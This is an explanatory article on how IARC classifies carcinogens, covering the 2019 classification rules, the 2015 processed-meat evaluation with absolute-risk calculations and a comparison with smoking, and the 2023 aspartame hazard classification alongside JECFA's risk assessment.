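The old procedure considered mechanistic evidence only after a provisional classification. Under that procedure, tris(chloropropyl) phosphate would have started in Group 2B and cumyl hydroperoxide in Group 3. Cannabis smoking would also have started in Group 2B, unless the animal evidence was sufficient. The experts would then have had to argue for moving each agent up.

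In the current one-step procedure, limited human evidence, sufficient animal evidence or strong evidence of key characteristics of carcinogens is enough on its own to place an agent in Group 2B. An agent with strong mechanistic evidence no longer starts from a lower group.

This may have changed fewer classifications than one might expect, because Working Groups could already move agents up on mechanistic grounds, and IARC dates the growing influence of strong mechanistic evidence to 1991. The main benefit is probably that outsiders can now see which combinations lead to which group and check a classification against the published grades, as with the ten agents above.

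The old procedure also allowed mechanistic evidence to lower a classification, as happened with atrazine. When IARC re-evaluated it in 1998, the Working Group accepted that it caused mammary tumours in rats but concluded that the hormonal mechanism did not operate in humans, and moved it from Group 2B to Group 3. The current table has a row for this situation. By 2025, however, the experts had limited evidence from people, tumours at a second site in rats, and strong evidence of several key characteristics.

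### Group 3 and the end of Group 4

The 2019 revision removed Group 4, so an agent with good evidence that it is not a carcinogen now goes in Group 3, as caprolactam did. The Working Group may add a sentence describing such an agent as well studied and "without evidence of carcinogenic activity".

The experts can add this sentence if studies of both people and animals suggest that the agent does not cause cancer. They can also add it if animal studies suggest this and mechanistic tests relevant to human cancer give strong negative results.

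Few agents could have qualified for Group 4. IARC notes that even several excellent human studies cannot rule out a very small risk, and researchers have less reason to keep studying a chemical that looks harmless. If the category were almost empty, people might also wrongly conclude that IARC had checked everything else and found it suspicious.

Merging Group 4 into Group 3 made Group 3 harder to interpret. It now contains agents that hardly anyone has studied, as well as any that researchers have studied well and found no reason to suspect. It also contains agents whose animal tumours the experts discounted and agents with only limited animal evidence. A chemical that caused tumours in a single rat experiment can therefore be in the same group as caprolactam, which was formerly in Group 4. Readers have to consult an agent's Monograph to find out why it is in Group 3.

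A Group 3 classification does not mean that a chemical is safe. The evidence that a chemical causes cancer is stronger for one in Group 2B than for one in Group 3, but this does not establish which is safer, because the Group 3 chemical may not have been properly tested.

### What the groups leave out

None of the rows in the table refers to potency. Two agents with the same three grades go in the same group even if one causes a thousand times as much cancer as the other at the same dose.

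The groups also don't reflect how much of a substance people are exposed to. Atrazine and alachlor are both in Group 2A. Atrazine is still heavily used outside the European Union and several other countries that have banned it. Alachlor was once among the world's most heavily used weedkillers, but its use fell sharply after regulators began restricting it in the 1990s. Cattley and colleagues report that factory and farm workers have the highest exposures to these pesticides, while estimates for the general population are typically low, yet the classification is the same for workers and the public.

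The label "probably carcinogenic" doesn't tell cannabis smokers their own risk, because it is the same for someone who smokes every day and someone who tried it once. Diego Kaen, a former president of Argentina's association of clinical oncologists, told Cazeneuve that researchers still need to find out how the risk changes with dose, regular use and years of smoking.

IARC uses the words "probably" and "possibly" only to rank the strength of evidence. It gives them "no quantitative significance", whereas in ordinary English "probably" suggests a chance of more than half, and "possibly" a smaller one. A 2A classification therefore doesn't mean that an agent has a 60% or 90% chance of being a carcinogen, let alone that someone exposed to it will probably get cancer.

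The groups reflect the strength of the evidence, so an agent can move between them without becoming more or less dangerous. Several Group 2A agents are among IARC's priorities for 2025–2029, and IARC expects that stronger evidence could move some of them to Group 1. Such a move would not change the risk to people who have worked with a chemical for twenty years, though it may give them better reason to worry. Headlines may still suggest that the chemical has become more dangerous.

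### Is mechanistic evidence enough on its own?

Cumyl hydroperoxide is in Group 2B even though no study has provided sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in any species. One could object that this overstates the evidence, because some harmless chemicals also have key characteristics of carcinogens. A chemical might damage cells in a dish but never cause a tumour, perhaps because the liver breaks it down first or the body repairs the damage.

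The seriousness of this objection depends on how many of the chemicals under review are carcinogens and how often non-carcinogens pass the same mechanistic tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of carcinogens and 20% of non-carcinogens would be graded "strong". If 100 out of 1,000 chemicals are carcinogens, 80 of them get this grade, but so do 180 of the 900 non-carcinogens. Only 80 of the 260 chemicals graded "strong", or 31%, are carcinogens. If half of the 1,000 chemicals are carcinogens, the share of "strong" chemicals that are carcinogens rises to 80%.

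The second case may be closer to IARC's situation, because IARC mostly reviews agents that people already suspect of causing cancer. The criteria are also stricter than the objection implies. For example, experiments on bacteria or animal cells in a dish are not normally enough on their own for a grade of "strong".

There is also a practical argument for using mechanistic evidence. IARC points out that good human studies and lifetime rodent experiments may exist for only a fraction of the agents people encounter. If Working Groups always waited for them, many chemicals would stay in Group 3 for lack of data, and some readers would find that reassuring. Even a 31% chance that a widely used chemical causes cancer would be worth knowing, and "possibly carcinogenic" seems a fair way to describe it.

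The objection is therefore weaker against 2B than it first looks. It is stronger against the class route to 2A, which allows an agent to be classified as "probably" carcinogenic without any cancer evidence of its own. The related agent must be in Group 1 or 2A, but it could itself have reached 2A through the class route. The rule's wording allows such a chain, although the Working Group would need strong evidence of a shared mechanism each time.

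Mechanistic evidence can also raise an agent's classification in five rows of the table but lower it in only two. Raising it requires strong evidence of key characteristics or of membership in a class, while lowering it requires strong evidence that the mechanism in animals does not operate in humans. A cautious health agency might choose this imbalance because people can die if a carcinogen is missed. But a classification based only on mechanistic evidence is then partly a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

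Better data on non-carcinogens would help settle the matter. IARC has started to examine the tests. Its *Evidence Synthesis and Classification Branch (ESC)* lists a 2025 paper by DeMarini and colleagues on a workshop that assessed which laboratory measurements to use as mechanistic evidence. To estimate how often non-carcinogens pass, researchers would also need many chemicals known not to cause cancer. IARC's list is little help because caprolactam is the only agent IARC ever put in Group 4.

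## From a Group 1 label to a risk estimate: processed meat

IARC placed processed meat in Group 1 because studies of people provided sufficient evidence that it causes cancer, which is the simplest way to qualify for the group. When IARC announced the classification in October 2015, newspapers reported that bacon was as dangerous as cigarettes. The same studies show how much the risk rises with the amount eaten, so readers can check that claim with a few more figures.

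### The October 2015 evaluation

IARC defines processed meat as meat that has been salted, cured, fermented, smoked or otherwise treated to improve its flavour or make it keep, such as ham, sausages, hot dogs and corned beef. Red meat means the unprocessed muscle of mammals, such as beef, pork and lamb. According to IARC's *Q&A on the carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat*, advisers recommended both as high priorities for evaluation in 2014. Studies had suggested that they might slightly raise the risk of several cancers, and even a small increase could matter because so many people eat meat.

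The Working Group consisted of 22 scientists from ten countries. They considered more than 800 studies of cancer in people and gave most weight to large cohort studies of the general population. Bouvard, Loomis and colleagues (2015), in *Carcinogenicity of consumption of red and processed meat*, summarise the results for colorectal cancer, which had the most data:

| | Processed meat | Red meat |
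|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies that found a positive association | 12 of 18 | 7 of 14 |
| Case–control studies that found one | 6 of 9 | 7 of 15 |
| Pooled increase in risk | 18% per 50 g a day | 17% per 100 g a day |
| 95% confidence interval | 10% to 28% | 5% to 31% |
| Human evidence | Sufficient | Limited |
| Animal evidence | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| Mechanistic evidence | Moderate | Strong |
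| Group | 1 | 2A |

The pooled figures come from a 2011 meta-analysis by other researchers, which combined the results of ten cohort studies.

A majority of the Working Group judged the human evidence on processed meat sufficient. These members thought chance, bias and confounding were unlikely explanations because studies in different populations found the same association. They were less confident about red meat because several of the best studies showed no clear association, and other features of people's diets and lives might explain the associations found in other studies.

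The mechanistic evidence was stronger for red meat than for processed meat, but this couldn't make up for the weaker human evidence. The difference in group is a poor guide to the difference in risk. IARC noted in its Q&A that researchers had estimated similar risks for a typical portion of each, although the estimate for red meat holds only if red meat does cause cancer.

### Bacon beside cigarettes

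The result leaked to British newspapers before IARC announced it. On 22 October the Daily Mail reported that bacon, burgers and sausages were "as big a cancer threat as cigarettes", a claim that Full Fact's *Processed meat isn't as big a cause of cancer as smoking* (2015) rated inaccurate. On 26 October, the day of the announcement, a Guardian headline read "Processed meats pose same cancer risk as smoking and asbestos, reports say".

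The claim soon reached New Zealand. RNZ's *How the media butchered the story about the cancer risks of meat* (2015) describes a television presenter telling viewers that bacon was "as bad for you as smoking, apparently", and a reporter waving meat and cigarettes at people in the street. Lumley had anticipated this when the leak appeared, pointing out that Group 1 already included plutonium, sunlight and Chinese-style salted fish, and that these were not equally dangerous.

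Some reporters were more careful. The AP article *WHO* put processed meat in "the same danger category as smoking or asbestos", but immediately added that a slice of salami is not as dangerous as a cigarette. But "danger category" is still the wrong name, because the group reflects only the strength of the evidence.

IARC had tried to prevent the mistake. In its Q&A, it wrote that classifying processed meat in the same group as other carcinogens "does NOT mean that they are all equally dangerous". In the press release (IARC, 2015), Kurt Straif, then head of the Monographs programme, said that an individual's risk of colorectal cancer from processed meat "remains small".

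On 29 October, WHO clarified that the review "does not ask people to stop eating processed meats" but indicates that eating less can lower the risk of colorectal cancer (statement reproduced in Barnes, 2015). WHO had already advised moderation in 2002. WHO spokesman Gregory Härtl told The Irish Times that people had "misinterpreted" the original message, according to The National Provisioner, a trade magazine.

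Sandman (2016) points out that people had discussed a link between processed meat and cancer since at least the 1970s, when there was a controversy over nitrites, a type of preservative. The only change was that IARC had reviewed the research again.

IARC gave the public the 18% figure, but neither the press release nor the Q&A included the baseline risk of colorectal cancer that readers needed to make sense of it.

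### From 18% to cases per thousand

Suppose that someone has a 5% chance of getting colorectal cancer during their life. If they eat 50 g more processed meat every day, which is about three rashers of bacon, their relative risk is 1.18:

5% × 1.18 = 5.9%

The absolute increase is 0.9 percentage points. Among 1,000 people who eat the extra meat, about 59 get colorectal cancer instead of 50, so the meat causes about 9 more cases.

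The real baseline varies by country and sex. SEER's *Statistics at a Glance*, from the US National Cancer Institute, gives a lifetime risk of colorectal (bowel) cancer of 3.9% for Americans, using data from 2021–2023. Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer risk* gives 5% for women and 6% for men born in the UK in 1961. The last column below repeats the calculation with the ends of the confidence interval, 1.10 and 1.28.

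| Population | Baseline | With 50 g more a day | Extra cases per 1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, both sexes | 3.9% | 4.6% | 7 | 4 to 11 |
| UK women | 5% | 5.9% | 9 | 5 to 14 |
| UK men | 6% | 7.1% | 11 | 6 to 17 |

The statistician David Spiegelhalter did the same calculation for the press in 2015, starting from a lifetime risk of 6%. Full Fact quotes him as saying that if 100 people ate a bacon sandwich every day of their lives, 7 of them would get bowel cancer instead of 6.

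These results assume, among other things, that the baseline describes people who don't eat processed meat. National figures include people who already eat plenty of it, so they are a little too high. Cancer Research UK attributes 13% of UK bowel cancers to processed meat. Removing those cases lowers the baseline for women from 5% to about 4.4% and the number of extra cases from 9 to 8. The correction is small, and it is barely needed for someone who already eats an average amount and adds 50 g.

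The calculation also assumes that risk rises in a straight line with the amount eaten. Somebody who eats 50 g once a week, or about 7 g a day, would then have a 2.6% higher risk. With a 5% baseline, this is just over one extra case per 1,000 people. The assumption may not hold at such low intakes. IARC could not tell from the data whether there is a safe level, and WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) repeats this.

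A further assumption is that 50 g of one processed meat does as much harm as 50 g of another. In IARC's *Red Meat and Processed Meat* (2018), the Working Group acknowledged that processing methods differ, for example in whether they use nitrite, but it could not separate the products using the cancer data. The 18% is therefore an average across ham, salami, hot dogs and the other processed meats people reported eating.

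The most important assumption is that the meat causes the whole 18%. People who eat a lot of processed meat may also drink more alcohol, exercise less or eat fewer vegetables, and they get a good deal of their calories from meat. The better studies adjusted for these factors, but only as accurately as they could measure them.

When the Working Group called confounding an unlikely explanation, it was judging whether confounding could explain the whole association. Confounding might still explain part of it. If it explained half, processed meat would remain a Group 1 carcinogen, but the 9 extra cases would become 4 or 5. The true effect could also be larger than 18%, because the studies relied on people's memories of what they ate.

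### The same calculation for smoking

Kevin McConway, a statistician at the Open University, told Full Fact that about 1 in 100 lifelong non-smokers in the UK get lung cancer, compared with more than 20 in 100 lifelong pack-a-day smokers. The relative risk is therefore over 20, and the absolute increase is at least 190 extra cases per 1,000 smokers, about twenty times the figure for 50 g of processed meat a day.

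*The cumulative risk of lung cancer among current, ex- and never-smokers*, a study of men in four European countries, found somewhat lower risks, partly because it counted lung cancers only up to the age of 75. In Germany, the risk was 0.6% for men who had never smoked and 14.3% for current smokers, a difference of 137 cases per 1,000. The Italian figures give a difference of 132. By these estimates, smoking still causes about fifteen times as many extra cases as the meat does.

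For smoking, the relative risk must be applied to the risk among nonsmokers. Suppose that a quarter of a population smokes, and that smokers have a 20% risk of lung cancer and everyone else has a 1% risk. The average risk is 5.75%. Multiplying that average by the relative risk of 20 would give smokers an impossible 115% risk. The same mistake went almost unnoticed with processed meat because a relative risk of 1.18 raises the average only slightly above the risk among unexposed people.

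Counting cases understates how much more harmful smoking is than eating processed meat, because lung cancer is more often fatal than colorectal cancer. SEER expects 158,850 new cases of colorectal cancer and 55,230 deaths from it in the US in 2026, compared with 229,410 new cases and 124,990 deaths for lung cancer. Smoking also causes many other cancers, while colorectal cancer is the only one that IARC has found processed meat to cause.

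The comparison between smoking and processed meat also depends on the amounts chosen. A pack of cigarettes a day and three rashers of bacon a day are both plausible habits, but there is no basis for treating them as equivalent doses. Comparing one cigarette a week with a pound of ham a day would make the gap in risk smaller.

For bowel cancer alone, the headlines were close to correct. Cancer Research UK reports that current smokers have a 17–21% higher risk of bowel cancer than people who have never smoked, about the same increase as for eating 50 g of processed meat a day. Cigarettes are much more dangerous overall because they also cause lung cancer and other cancers.

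Straif made a more careful comparison in an interview that IARC (2015) published on the day of the announcement. He called the risk from meat small, "about the order of magnitude" of the risk of lung cancer from passive smoking. He presumably meant relative risks. If passive smoking raised a non-smoker's 1% risk of lung cancer by 18%, it would cause about 2 extra cases per 1,000 people, compared with 9 from the meat. The number for meat is higher because colorectal cancer is more common than lung cancer among people who don't smoke.

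### A small risk shared by many people

The Q&A also contained estimates of how many people die each year from cancers due to various causes. They came from the Global Burden of Disease Project, an international research effort that estimates how much illness and death different causes produce:

| Cause | Cancer deaths per year worldwide |
|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | About 1 million |
| Alcohol | 600,000 |
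| Air pollution | More than 200,000 |
| Diets high in processed meat | About 34,000 |

Tobacco smoking, alcoholic drinks, outdoor air pollution and processed meat are all in IARC's Group 1, yet tobacco causes about thirty times as many cancer deaths as processed meat. The project estimated that diets high in red meat would account for 50,000 deaths a year if red meat does cause cancer. An agent in Group 2A may therefore kill more people than one in Group 1. These estimates are more than a decade old, so they are a better guide to rough proportions than to current death counts.

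If an exposure really is the cause, and everyone exposed has the same relative risk, the share of all cases due to it is:

share of cases = p × (RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p × (RR − 1)]

Here p is the proportion of people exposed and RR is the relative risk. If 15% of people have a habit that raises their risk by 18%, it causes 2.6% of all cases. If 80% of people have the habit, it causes 12.6%, although the increase in risk for each person who has it is still 18%.

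Smoking and a daily 50 g of processed meat raise the risk of bowel cancer by about the same proportion, but Cancer Research UK attributes 13% of UK cases to processed meat and only 7% to smoking, probably because far more people eat processed meat than smoke. Cancer Research UK's *Bowel cancer statistics* gives 48,213 new cases a year, so 13% would be roughly 6,300 cases. This is approximate because the percentage is for 2015 and the number of cases is for later years.

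A person who enjoys bacon might reasonably accept an extra lifetime risk of 9 in 1,000, while a health ministry might reasonably want to prevent some of those 6,300 cases. In the press release, Straif called the individual risk small but the effect on the number of cancers worldwide "of public health importance".

### The dispute over certainty and size

In 2019 the *Annals of Internal Medicine* published several systematic reviews of meat and health by NutriRECS, a project that develops dietary recommendations. *Caveats for the Good and Bad of Dietary Red Meat* reports that the reviewers found any absolute effect of red and processed meat on cancer to be very small, and the certainty of the evidence to be "low to very low".

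Based on these reviews, a 14-member panel suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they do now. The panel called this a weak recommendation, as *Can Meat and Meat-Products Induce Oxidative Stress?* notes. It also considered people's preferences, since the reviewers had found that meat eaters were generally unwilling to change their diets for health reasons.

NutriRECS and IARC disagree about the hazard. Most of the IARC Working Group thought the studies established that processed meat causes colorectal cancer. The NutriRECS panel doubted that the studies could establish cause and effect, though it did not find that processed meat is harmless.

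They disagree much less about the size of the risk. For people who eat 50 g every day, an increase of 9 cases per 1,000 over a lifetime could fairly be called very small, and IARC itself called the individual risk small. The advice to carry on eating meat depends mainly on whether such a risk is worth avoiding, a judgement that cancer studies cannot settle.

Much of the argument that followed was about how to grade evidence. NutriRECS used GRADE, a system that starts observational studies at a low rating and randomised trials at a high one. Many nutrition researchers replied that this standard suits medicines better than diets. A trial would have to control what thousands of people eat for decades, which *Meat and Human Health* gives as the reason most research on meat and cancer is observational.

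Other reviewers have reached a different verdict on similar studies. *Meat and Human Health* reports that the World Cancer Research Fund's review programme judged the evidence on processed meat to be strong because results varied little between studies, risk rose with the amount eaten, and there were plausible mechanisms. But when Meinilä and Virtanen (2024), in *Meat and meat products*, assessed systematic reviews for the Nordic countries' dietary recommendations, they found the quality of the reviews "on average critically low".

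*Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, the project's plan for the reviews, had contrasted the observational studies with the Women's Health Initiative, a large US trial in which women on a low-fat diet cut their red meat by 20%. A trial like this is a weak test of whether meat causes cancer. A woman who ate 75 g a day would cut only 15 g. If the risk rises by 17% per 100 g, her risk of colorectal cancer would fall by less than 3%, which would be hard to detect even in a very large trial.

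IARC has the stronger case that processed meat can cause cancer. Observational studies were enough to show that smoking causes lung cancer, although nobody has run a long-term trial of smoking either. The sceptics have a stronger case about the size of the effect. Confounding could hardly produce the twentyfold difference in lung cancer risk between smokers and non-smokers, but it could easily produce a few percentage points of the 18% increase in risk linked to processed meat.

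Haile, Harding, McGlaughlin and colleagues (2025) published another estimate in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat*, in *Nature Medicine*. They used the Burden of Proof method, which is deliberately cautious. It models how risk changes with intake, compared with eating none, and allows for disagreement between studies, as *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* explains. They found that people who ate between 0.78 and 55 g of processed meat a day had, on average, at least a 7% higher risk of colorectal cancer.

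The new analysis's 7% and IARC's 18% measure different things. The 18% is a best estimate for eating 50 g a day, while the 7% is a cautious minimum averaged over smaller and larger amounts. The middle of that range is about 28 g a day, where the older estimate would give roughly 10%. With a 5% baseline risk, 7% and 10% come to 3.5 and 5 extra cases per 1,000 people. The new analysis therefore lowers the estimate somewhat, but by less than the gap between 7% and 18% suggests.

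Haile and colleagues gave the association two stars, a rating they say reflects "weak relationships or inconsistent input evidence". Two stars could mean that the effect is doubtful or that it is real but small, so the rating doesn't clearly separate hazard from risk. An IARC classification has the opposite limitation, since a real but tiny effect can qualify for Group 1. Despite the low rating, the researchers saw merit in continuing to advise people to limit processed meat, because colorectal cancer and the other diseases they studied are so common.

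How much meat people should eat also depends on its nutritional benefits. The 2015 Working Group did not consider these benefits, which were outside its task. WHO is preparing a guideline on the best intake of animal-source foods and has commissioned systematic reviews of cancer and other health outcomes to inform it. As of September 2026, WHO planned to include recommendations in the guideline on how much red and processed meat to eat.

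## Aspartame in 2023: a hazard classification and a risk assessment side by side

On 14 July 2023, IARC released a hazard classification of aspartame and JECFA released a risk assessment, whereas readers had to piece together the size of the risk from processed meat from several sources. Aspartame is an artificial sweetener, about 200 times as sweet as sugar, which manufacturers have used in diet drinks, chewing gum, yogurt and cough drops since the 1980s. IARC placed it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic to humans". JECFA kept the acceptable daily intake at 40 mg per kilogram of body weight, the level it set in 1981.

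### Nomination, leak and joint release

IARC's advisers gave aspartame high priority for evaluation in 2019. Earlier studies of people had mostly found no link with cancer, but some newer ones suggested links with blood cancers in men, pancreatic cancer and tumours of the urinary tract, according to *Assessment of Aspartame (E951) Occurrence in Selected Foods and Beverages* (2023). IARC did not base its classification on any of these cancers. Separately, the Codex Committee on Food Additives, which works on international food standards, asked JECFA to look at aspartame again.

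IARC's Working Group of 25 experts met in Lyon from 6 to 13 June 2023, and JECFA met in Geneva from 27 June to 6 July. As part of coordination between IARC and WHO, IARC told JECFA its result in confidence, and staff from each programme attended the other's meeting. IARC's full monograph, *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024), records that three of the seven observers in Lyon also sat on JECFA's panel.

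On 26 June IARC posted *Aspartame Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2023), which explained that the hazard classification and the risk assessment would be released together because it was important to look at both. Three days later the press reported that IARC was about to call aspartame a possible carcinogen. According to the Western Standard, IARC responded that the results were confidential until 14 July and that everyone at the meeting had signed a confidentiality agreement. JECFA hadn't finished its meeting when the story broke, so for two weeks people had heard about the hazard but had no new risk assessment to set beside it.

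The table compares what the two bodies did, using IARC and JECFA's *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) and JECFA's *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023):

| | IARC | JECFA |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can aspartame cause cancer in humans? | Does aspartame in food and drink harm health at the levels people consume? |
| Harms considered | Cancer | Cancer and other harms, such as diabetes |
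| Exposures considered | Any, including at work | Diet only |
| Evidence used | Publicly available studies | Publicly available studies and unpublished reports |
| Human evidence on cancer | Limited for liver cancer, inadequate for other cancers | Not convincing |
| Animal evidence on cancer | Limited | No concern |
| Answer | Group 2B | Keep the acceptable daily intake; no health concern from diet |

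The two bodies' evidence differed less than the table suggests. Hardly any data existed on workers who inhale aspartame, so IARC's wider remit added little evidence. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had already made many unpublished industry studies public, so IARC could read them too.

### Three studies of liver cancer

Few researchers have measured how much aspartame people consume. The body breaks it down into substances that also come from ordinary food, so there is no validated blood or urine test for it. Most studies rely on people's reports of their diet drink consumption instead. These reports are most useful for the years when aspartame was the only sweetener in diet drinks. Most American producers had switched to aspartame alone by the mid-1980s, but according to IARC, some countries' diet drinks began to contain blends of sweeteners from the mid-1990s.

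The Working Group found three cohort studies of liver cancer that used diet drinks in this way. Together they followed nearly two million people. The study sizes below come from *Aspartame and recent WHO statements*, a page by the supplement seller ESN. The estimates come from JECFA and are hazard ratios, which can be read much like relative risks.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Result (95% confidence interval) |
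|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, ten European countries (2016) | 477,000 | New cases of hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer | 1.06 (1.03 to 1.09) for each 330 ml serving a week |
| Two US cohorts combined (2022) | 553,000 | New cases of liver cancer | 1.13 (1.02 to 1.25), only in people with diabetes and up to 12 years of follow-up |
| Cancer Prevention Study II, US (2022) | 934,000 | Deaths from liver cancer | Positive only in some subgroups |

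The European result looks small because it is for one serving a week. If each weekly serving multiplies the risk by 1.06, someone who drinks a can every day has a risk about 50% higher (1.06⁷ ≈ 1.50). If the lifetime risk of liver cancer is 1%, the drinks would cause 5 extra cases per 1,000 daily drinkers, which is not far below the estimate for 50 g of processed meat a day. This assumes that the drinks cause the increase, which the Working Group could not establish.

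Chance was one reason, because the European estimate relied on 101 cases of liver cancer and the other two studies found an association only in certain subgroups, which can easily happen by chance when researchers examine several. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Sweeteners and Cancer* describes the third study as finding no association with liver cancer, which matches IARC's account only for the cohort as a whole.

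Bias was another concern. Most of the cohort studies recorded diet only once, at the start, and then followed people for years while their habits and the drinks' recipes changed. JECFA also lists reverse causality, where the disease or its early stages cause the exposure. A doctor may advise someone with diabetes or a failing liver to give up sugary drinks, and that person may switch to diet drinks a few years before being diagnosed with cancer.

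Reverse causality might explain why the combined US study found an association only in the earlier years of follow-up, because a carcinogen that takes decades to act should show its effect later. Another possible explanation is that a single questionnaire was probably a poor guide to what people were drinking by the later years.

Confounding is a particular problem because people who are overweight or have diabetes have good reason to choose diet drinks, and both conditions are associated with liver cancer. The Working Group drew a diagram of the likely causes and concluded that a study should adjust at least for age, sex, body mass index, socioeconomic status, diabetes and sugar intake. IARC reasoned that adjusting for body mass index would also deal with hepatitis infection, alcohol and smoking, because all three are connected with it through socioeconomic status. That seems optimistic,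 because chronic hepatitis is such a strong cause of liver cancer that even a slight difference in infection rates between people who consume diet drinks and those who don't could produce a hazard ratio of 1.06.

Marjorie McCullough, the third study's lead author, was a member of the Working Group. IARC's safeguards for members who have published on an agent therefore applied to one of the three studies that determined the classification.

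### Other cancers

The French cohort NutriNet-Santé measured aspartame intake from all foods by asking 102,865 adults for repeated 24-hour records of what they ate and matching the products to their ingredients. *Aspartame and Human Health* (2025) reports that, over a median of 7.8 years, people with a higher intake had a 15% higher risk of cancer than people who consumed none. Women with a higher intake had a 22% higher risk of breast cancer than women who consumed none.

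JECFA reported details of the study that weaken the case against aspartame. The higher consumers took in an average of 47 mg a day, less than the amount in a quarter of a can of diet drink, and the lower consumers only 3 mg. Yet the lower consumers had a 12% higher risk of cancer than non-consumers. If aspartame were the cause, one would expect a larger difference in risk between the two groups, since the higher consumers took in fifteen times as much. The associations also shrank and lost statistical significance when the analysis covered only people with at least four days of food records, whose intake the researchers knew best. The study did not cover liver cancer, and IARC found its results inconsistent with other studies.

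Results for blood cancers were mixed too. One US cohort found that men who consumed at least 143 mg of aspartame a day had 1.64 times the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma and 3.36 times the risk of multiple myeloma, but women had no increase. Two other US cohorts found no association with blood cancers. Three case–control studies found no association with brain cancer.

### Rats, mice and mechanisms

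JECFA reviewed 12 experiments in which researchers fed aspartame to rats or mice and looked for cancer. Only those from the Ramazzini Institute in Italy gave positive results. IARC counted increases in tumours in two species and both sexes, which by themselves would meet the definition of sufficient evidence. But the Working Group graded the evidence limited because of doubts about how the Institute had designed and reported the studies.

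The Working Group was concerned that the analysis did not adjust for litter. In two of the studies exposure began before birth, and pups from the same litter share genes and a womb. If one litter is prone to cancer, ten sick pups may reflect that tendency rather than ten independent effects of the sweetener. The Working Group also questioned some of the lymphoma diagnoses, so it set those aside and looked at the other tumours.

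A minority of the Working Group did not share these doubts. They graded the animal evidence sufficient and therefore supported Group 2A.

JECFA was more sceptical than the majority of the IARC working group. The Institute let its animals live until they died naturally, and old animals get more cancer anyway. In male mice, the share with liver cancer rose steadily with dose, from 5.1% of untreated animals to 18.1% of those on the highest dose. JECFA gave this little weight because up to 26.3% of untreated male mice in earlier experiments at the same laboratory had developed liver cancer, and because female mice showed no increase. Both points are reasonable, but untreated animals in the same experiment are usually a better comparison than animals from past ones, so the historical figures don't fully justify discounting the trend.

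IARC also graded the mechanistic evidence as limited. Experiments consistently showed that aspartame causes oxidative stress, one of the key characteristics of carcinogens, and a few suggested chronic inflammation. Tests for DNA damage gave conflicting results.

JECFA's main argument was that enzymes in the gut break aspartame down completely, into roughly 50% phenylalanine, 40% aspartic acid and 10% methanol by weight, so none of it reaches the bloodstream intact. JECFA's *Safety evaluation of certain food additives* (2024) points out that tomato juice contains six times as much methanol as the aspartame in diet cola produces, and that 100 g of chicken supplies 12.5 times as much phenylalanine. IARC accepted the same facts about digestion, which make a direct effect on the liver hard to explain but leave an indirect one possible. The joint summary calls for more research on insulin, for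 example, because aspartame raised insulin levels in rodents.

### How JECFA derived 40 mg per kilogram

An acceptable daily intake normally starts from the highest dose at which an animal study found no harm. For aspartame, this was 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, in rats that ate it for 104 weeks. It was also the highest dose in the study, so the experiment never found the dose at which harm begins. JECFA divided it by an uncertainty factor of 100:

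4,000 ÷ 100 = 40 mg per kg per day

By convention, the 100 consists of a factor of ten in case humans are more sensitive than rats and another factor of ten in case some humans are more sensitive than others. For an adult who weighs 70 kg, the limit is:

70 kg × 40 mg per kg = 2,800 mg a day

The joint press release, IARC and JECFA's *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released*, assumes that a can of diet drink contains 200 or 300 mg. The adult would therefore reach the limit at 14 cans of the weaker drink or just over 9 of the stronger, with no aspartame from anything else. The limit is lower for children because it depends on weight:

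| Body weight | Daily limit | Cans with 300 mg each | Cans with 200 mg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 800 mg | 2.7 | 4 |
| 40 kg | 1,600 mg | 5.3 | 8 |
| 70 kg | 2,800 mg | 9.3 | 14 |

The president of the Calorie Control Council, which represents makers of low-calorie foods, told Nutrition Insight's *Sweet relief?* (2023) that an average person of 150 lb (68 kg) would need about 14 cans a day "to raise any safety concern". This is correct for the drink with less aspartame, but it leaves out the drink with more and the child.

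Assessing risk requires comparing the limit with what people consume. JECFA first did this for aspartame in 2023, more than forty years after setting the limit. It estimated that adults with a high intake consume up to 12 mg per kg of body weight a day (30% of the limit) and children up to 20 mg per kg (50%). It had no estimates from the WHO African Region but thought intakes there were unlikely to fall outside the range found elsewhere.

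JECFA also considered harms other than cancer. In the French cohort, consumers of aspartame had a 63% higher risk of type 2 diabetes, a stronger association than the study found for cancer. JECFA was not convinced by this either, because several clinical studies had found no significant effect on blood sugar and the cohort had identified diabetes from medication and participants' reports.

### What the limit does not guarantee

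Drinking more than the limit on one day is not dangerous in itself, because the limit is a hundredth of the top dose given to the rats, which showed no harm. But the rat study doesn't prove that the risk below the limit is zero. About 60 rats of each sex at each dose were due to complete the 104 weeks. If the top dose gave cancer to one extra rat in 100, a group of 60 would have less than one extra case on average, and nobody would notice. Dividing the dose by 100 would reduce that risk to 1 in 10,000 if harm is proportional to dose, or to zero if the lower dose is below a threshold for harm.

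Toxicologists usually assume that chemicals that do not damage DNA have a threshold dose below which they cause no harm. JECFA's conclusion that aspartame raises no concern about DNA damage therefore bears on the intake limit as well as on the question of cancer.

The human studies are harder to reconcile with the limit, because they reported associations with cancer at intakes well below it. One can a day gives a 70 kg adult about 3 or 4 mg of aspartame per kilogram of body weight, roughly a tenth of the limit. If the European association with liver cancer were causal, people could drink well within the limit and still have a substantially higher risk. The higher consumers in the French study took in even less, about a sixtieth of the limit for a 70 kg adult. The acceptable daily intake is therefore reassuring about cancer only if JECFA was right not to be convinced by these studies. The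 number of cans needed to reach the limit is not evidence that JECFA was right, because the limit is based entirely on rat studies.

The limit is also unsuitable for people with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which phenylalanine builds up in the body. It does not indicate whether sweeteners do any good. In May 2023, WHO suggested against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight, because the evidence did not show a long-term benefit.

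### Do the two verdicts conflict?

The two findings on aspartame are usually said not to contradict each other, because IARC assessed the hazard and JECFA the risk. Francesco Branca, WHO's director of nutrition and food safety, said in the press release on the findings that safety was "not a major concern" at common doses but that researchers should investigate the possible effects further.

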